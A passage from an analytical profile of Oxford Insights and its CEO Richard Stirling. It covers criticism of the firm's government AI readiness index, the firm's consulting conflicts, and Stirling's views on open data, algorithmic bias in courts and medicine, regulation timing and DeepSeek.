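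UCLA's main complaint was that the index turns readiness into a number that seems more objective than it is. It favours things that are easy to count, such as infrastructure and published policies, over things that aren't, such as public acceptance of AI. UCLA also thought that the index reflected the priorities of developed countries and marginalised countries with incomplete data.

The complaint about missing countries was fair, and the 2025 edition fixed the most visible part of it by ranking all seven. The complaint about measurement still applies. On public sector adoption, the UK scores 68.93, below Uganda at 70.84 and Bhutan at 73.11. The pillar covers online government services as well as AI, which may explain some of this, but the scores seem a poor guide to which government uses AI more. Policy capacity has a similar problem, with Egypt and Serbia scoring 100 and the United States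 92.50.

The Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) grouped the Oxford Insights index with measures of AI development and adoption, not with indexes of governance and responsibility. That review came out before the index's 2025 edition, which has separate pillars for governance and resilience, but together they make up only a quarter of the score.

The firm concedes some of these limits. Iida and colleagues warned that China's score probably understates its abilities, because outsiders can't see much of what its government does. They thought a complete picture would place China higher than eighth, the rank it had reached after rising from 23rd in a year. They also promised to refine the method in 2026.

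In August 2026 the firm explained on its website that it was inviting governments to send in evidence for the index because an index can measure only what is visible. The submissions should reduce the number of real projects that researchers miss, but they may also favour governments with enough staff to prepare them well, or with the most interest in their rank.

### Ranking governments that are also clients

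Oxford Insights sells advice to governments and also ranks them, and it is open about the overlap. In the 2025 edition of the index, the CEO writes that the firm has supported "many" governments with their work on AI, but doesn't name them. The firm's website identifies public bodies in the UK, Bulgaria and Kenya as clients, and the index ranks those countries third, 59th and 68th.

This gives the firm an interest in the results. A government that scores badly may hire it to find out why, and one already paying for its advice presumably wants its rank to rise. The firm also encourages governments to use the index to guide what they do next, which is very close to what it sells. Readers can easily miss the connection. UCLA's critique examined the sources and missing data closely, but described Oxford Insights as a "research institution" and didn't mention its consulting.

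No published evidence shows that the firm has raised a client's score. Many of the 2024 figures came from outside organisations, which limits what the firm could adjust, and anyone can download the full 2025 dataset. The 2025 report also lists an outside advisory council, but one of its six members advises Bangladesh's AI programme and another is a director at AI Singapore, and the index ranks both countries. If the firm marked which governments had paid it in the past year beside their scores, readers could check whether it had favoured them.

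## What Stirling says about AI in government

Stirling gave the fullest account of his views on AI in an interview with The Astana Times in early 2025, after attending Digital Almaty, a technology conference in Kazakhstan. In the first part he praised the country's plans for an international AI centre, a training programme with Google and AI lessons for young people, adding that "time will tell how it plays out". His main suggestion was a general one, that Kazakhstan should do more to publicise its successful start-ups. He was more specific about data and, in the second part, *AI Reflects Society’s Biases, Says Oxford Insights CEO*, about bias and regulation.

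Stirling called AI tools a "little expert in my pocket" and said he used them to plan his time in new cities on work trips.

### The 2019 panel on AI and diplomacy

Stirling spoke in Brussels on 28 January 2019 at an event run by ITIF's Center for Data Innovation and DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats. His panel covered AI's effect on the balance between countries. ITIF's *The Impact of AI on Diplomacy and International Relations* (2019) lists the panel's planned questions, including whether Europe needed its own approach to AI and whether poorer countries would fall further behind.

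In *Event Recap*, Höne and Chivot (2019) summarised the speakers' answers for the organisers, mostly in paraphrase. Stirling warned that people who concentrated on advanced AI could overlook the use of AI at "lower levels", where it might look much like ordinary data analysis. In the military, for example, AI would matter for autonomous weapons but would also help get equipment to the right place at the right time. He wanted people to be sceptical about what AI applications promised.

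He also described AI as an amplifier of power that might make countries more equal or might entrench the gap between those that produce AI and those that only consume it. This claim is hard to disprove because it allows for either result. Andrew-Tony Camilleri, a Maltese official at the same event, gave a better reason to expect AI to make countries somewhat more equal. Malta had one person examining the European Commission's proposals while other countries had two or three, so software that could process documents would help it a lot. But Malta would probably have to buy that software from abroad, which is the dependence Stirling was worried about. Stirling advised each country to work out where its comparative advantage lay and invest there.

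### Publishing data so that models know a country

By 2025 Stirling had a more concrete remedy for countries that use AI developed elsewhere, which was to publish more about themselves. Most people rely on a few models, he argued, and companies train most of those in the United States or China. Because a model's answers reflect its training data, he said, a country that publishes little about itself will get answers that are partial or come "from someone else's perspective", and its people will use the models anyway because they are useful. This argument extends his 2014 case for open data by including AI developers among the data's users.

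He illustrated it with an extreme case in which nobody published any data about Kazakhstan, so no model could understand anything about the country. In practice, even if Kazakhstan's government published nothing, foreign journalists and historians would still write about the country, and models would learn from their work. The second danger he named is more realistic, that the models' answers would have an outsider's slant.

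Some evidence suggests that local material helps. In *Llama-3.1-Sherkala-8B-Chat* (2025), Koto and colleagues further trained a model from the American company Meta on 45.3 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in Kazakh, Russian, English and Turkish. The resulting model beat open models of a similar size on tests in Kazakh. This supports the general idea, but the extra training was on text, so it doesn't show whether releasing government tables of rainfall or spending would help.

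Tables may also help chatbots that can search the web, because they can look up a figure they didn't see in training. For that to work, the figure has to be easy to find and the file has to be readable. Stirling had told Canadian MPs how often British councils failed to publish readable files.

His argument has two larger gaps. A government decides what it publishes, so official data could give models the government's slant instead of a foreign one. Stirling also wanted models to reflect Kazakhstan's history and culture, for which digitised books, archives and independent newspapers would probably be more useful than statistics.

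The other gap is about who benefits. If Kazakhstan publishes its data openly, American and Chinese companies can train on it for free and sell the improved models back. Kazakhs would get better answers, but in Stirling's 2019 terms they would still be consumers. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends that developing economies adapt cheap, task-specific "small AI" to local languages and needs instead of building frontier models, the most capable general ones. Open local data would help with that too, and more of the benefit would stay in the country.

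### Bias, courts and medicine

Stirling's example of bias was an AI model that assisted with court decisions in the United States. It worked "pretty well for a while", he said, until somebody tested it and found that "the decision was purely being taken on the ethnic makeup" of the person in front of the court. The model had learned this from the court's past decisions, and so was "holding up a mirror to our society".

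He didn't name the court or the model, so the story is hard to check. The best-known American case is COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Judges in some places see it when they decide on bail or a sentence. For *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with what they did over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk.

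The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both findings can be true at once. Take two made-up groups of 100 people, and suppose that in each group 60% of those with a high score reoffend and 20% of those with a low score do:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scores | 50 | 20 |
| Low scores | 50 | 80 |
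| People who reoffend | 40 | 28 |
| People who don't | 60 | 72 |
| High scores among people who don't | 20 (33%) | 8 (11%) |

A high score means the same thing in both groups, but a harmless person in group A is three times as likely to get one. When two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can make both comparisons equal, so somebody has to choose which kind of fairness matters more.

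COMPAS is a poor match for Stirling's story. Race is not one of its inputs, it predicts reoffending instead of imitating earlier rulings, and a judge still makes the decision. Unequal error rates are a serious problem, but they don't amount to a decision made "purely" on ethnicity, so if he had COMPAS in mind, he exaggerated. His image of the mirror partly fits, because researchers usually measure reoffending by new arrests or charges, which depend on whom the police stop as well as on who commits crimes.

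He concluded from this that he "probably" wouldn't have AI in court but "probably" would have it in medicine, because courts take away life and liberty while medicine restores them. He added that he could understand people who didn't want it in medicine either.

The rule is appealing but doesn't hold up well, because courts also give people their liberty back. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) used records of bail decisions in New York City to simulate an algorithm that ranked defendants by risk. It estimated that the algorithm could cut the number of people in jail awaiting trial by up to 42% without increasing crime. A simulation is weaker evidence than a test in a working court, but a ban would harm people whom judges now jail unnecessarily.

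Medical software can do harm by withholding care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra help. It predicted how much each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. Less money was spent on black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software rated black patients as healthier than they were. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the black share of patients picked automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The harm came from the designers' choice of what to predict, and asking whether the software took away anyone's liberty would not have revealed it.

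A more useful test would be what happens to a person when the system is wrong, and whether they can find out and challenge it. The European Union's AI Act is closer to this, because it classes many AI systems used by judges and in medical devices as high risk and allows them subject to conditions such as human oversight.

Stirling was firmer in his view that society should discuss these uses and set boundaries that reflected the discussion, without being led by people who were "over-enthusiastic" or "over negative" about the technology. He didn't explain how a society would do this, and he had doubts about the usual way, which is to pass a law.

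### Regulating "too hard and too early"

Stirling told The Astana Times that regulating "too hard and too early" could "stifle an industry you want to grow". The newspaper put this remark straight after describing the AI Act, but didn't quote him mentioning the Act. He also said that a law is difficult to change once it exists, while AI was changing "week to week".

Stirling wanted privacy laws updated. He asked whether a person's image was personal data, whether he should be able to use a screenshot of the interview, and what to do about fake content attributed to a real person. He thought nobody had "properly got to the bottom of" these questions. Existing law at least partly answers some of them. Under EU and UK data protection law, a recognisable picture of someone generally counts as personal data, and the EU's AI Act requires deepfakes to be disclosed. Such rules are much harder to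 enforce against an anonymous person in another country.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* offers a practical answer to Stirling's point about timing. It proposes a narrow bill on the safety of frontier AI that would leave most technical details, such as thresholds, tests and reporting formats, to expert bodies, which could revise them without going back to parliament. However, unelected officials would then make more of the decisions, which is in some tension with Stirling's wish for society to set the limits.

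The worry about stifling an industry is harder to settle. Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford researcher on the ethics of AI, objected in comments published by the University of Oxford (2023) that the risks of existing systems and ways to address them were already known, so governments had no reason to delay "hard regulation". Stirling's court story is an example of such a risk. If a model did judge people by their ethnicity, a rule requiring tests before it was used would not have been premature.

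The strongest case against waiting concerns the most capable AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, which builds such models, argued that AI was advancing so fast that companies had to slow down to let work on preventing its risks catch up. The risks he named included losing control of AI systems and their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and he warned that commercial competition could make them worse. If he is right, a government that waits for the technology to settle may act after the damage is done.

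Amodei has since proposed principles for legislation, which *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies with access similar to an employee's, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing the frontier more generally. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors, and his position gives them grounds for suspicion. But these rules would apply mainly to a few very large developers and need not hold back a start-up in Almaty. Stirling's warning is therefore more persuasive against broad rules for everyone who uses AI than against narrow ones for frontier companies.

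The AI Act entered into force in 2024 and applies in stages. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. In December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. After four months, it is too early to tell whether these powers have stifled anything.

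### What DeepSeek changed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones at a much lower reported cost. Stirling told The Astana Times that until then most people had thought better AI came from more data and more data centres. He said DeepSeek had shown that there was "still some space left for innovation in the maths and algorithms", although developers still needed data and data centres.

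The design of DeepSeek's V3, the model underneath that release, shows what he meant. It has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts in training, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token because it sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. This saves a lot of computation. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, which excludes its earlier research and experiments.

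Stirling was right about the algorithms, though the change was less sudden than he made it sound. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* cites an OpenAI employee's estimate that the price of using AI models had fallen by 99% in 18 months, and treats DeepSeek as a sign of further savings. Better chips and competition also lower prices, so prices are only a rough measure of progress in algorithms. The same analysis supports his caution about computing power, one of the other two ingredients. Big technology firms were still investing hundreds of billions of dollars, and providers had more demand than they could meet.

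Cheaper models make it easier for a government to pay for an AI service, but they don't clean up the records the service runs on. Stirling thought the market was still early and would "really come alive" when every sector used AI routinely. He had said something similar in Brussels about the AI that people overlook.

### The risks he has discussed

In these two appearances, Stirling talked about biased decisions, privacy, fake content, models that portray a country from a foreign perspective, and a widening gap between the countries that make AI and those that use it. Neither the interview nor Höne and Chivot's summary records him discussing loss of control or catastrophic harm.

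More recently, his firm has written about frontier AI. In 2026 Oxford Insights published *There is no side to take on frontier AI*, *The case for bilateral AI safety* and *Pacing the frontier: the limits of voluntary restraint*. The firm's homepage lists these articles without authors, so they are not evidence of Stirling's own views.
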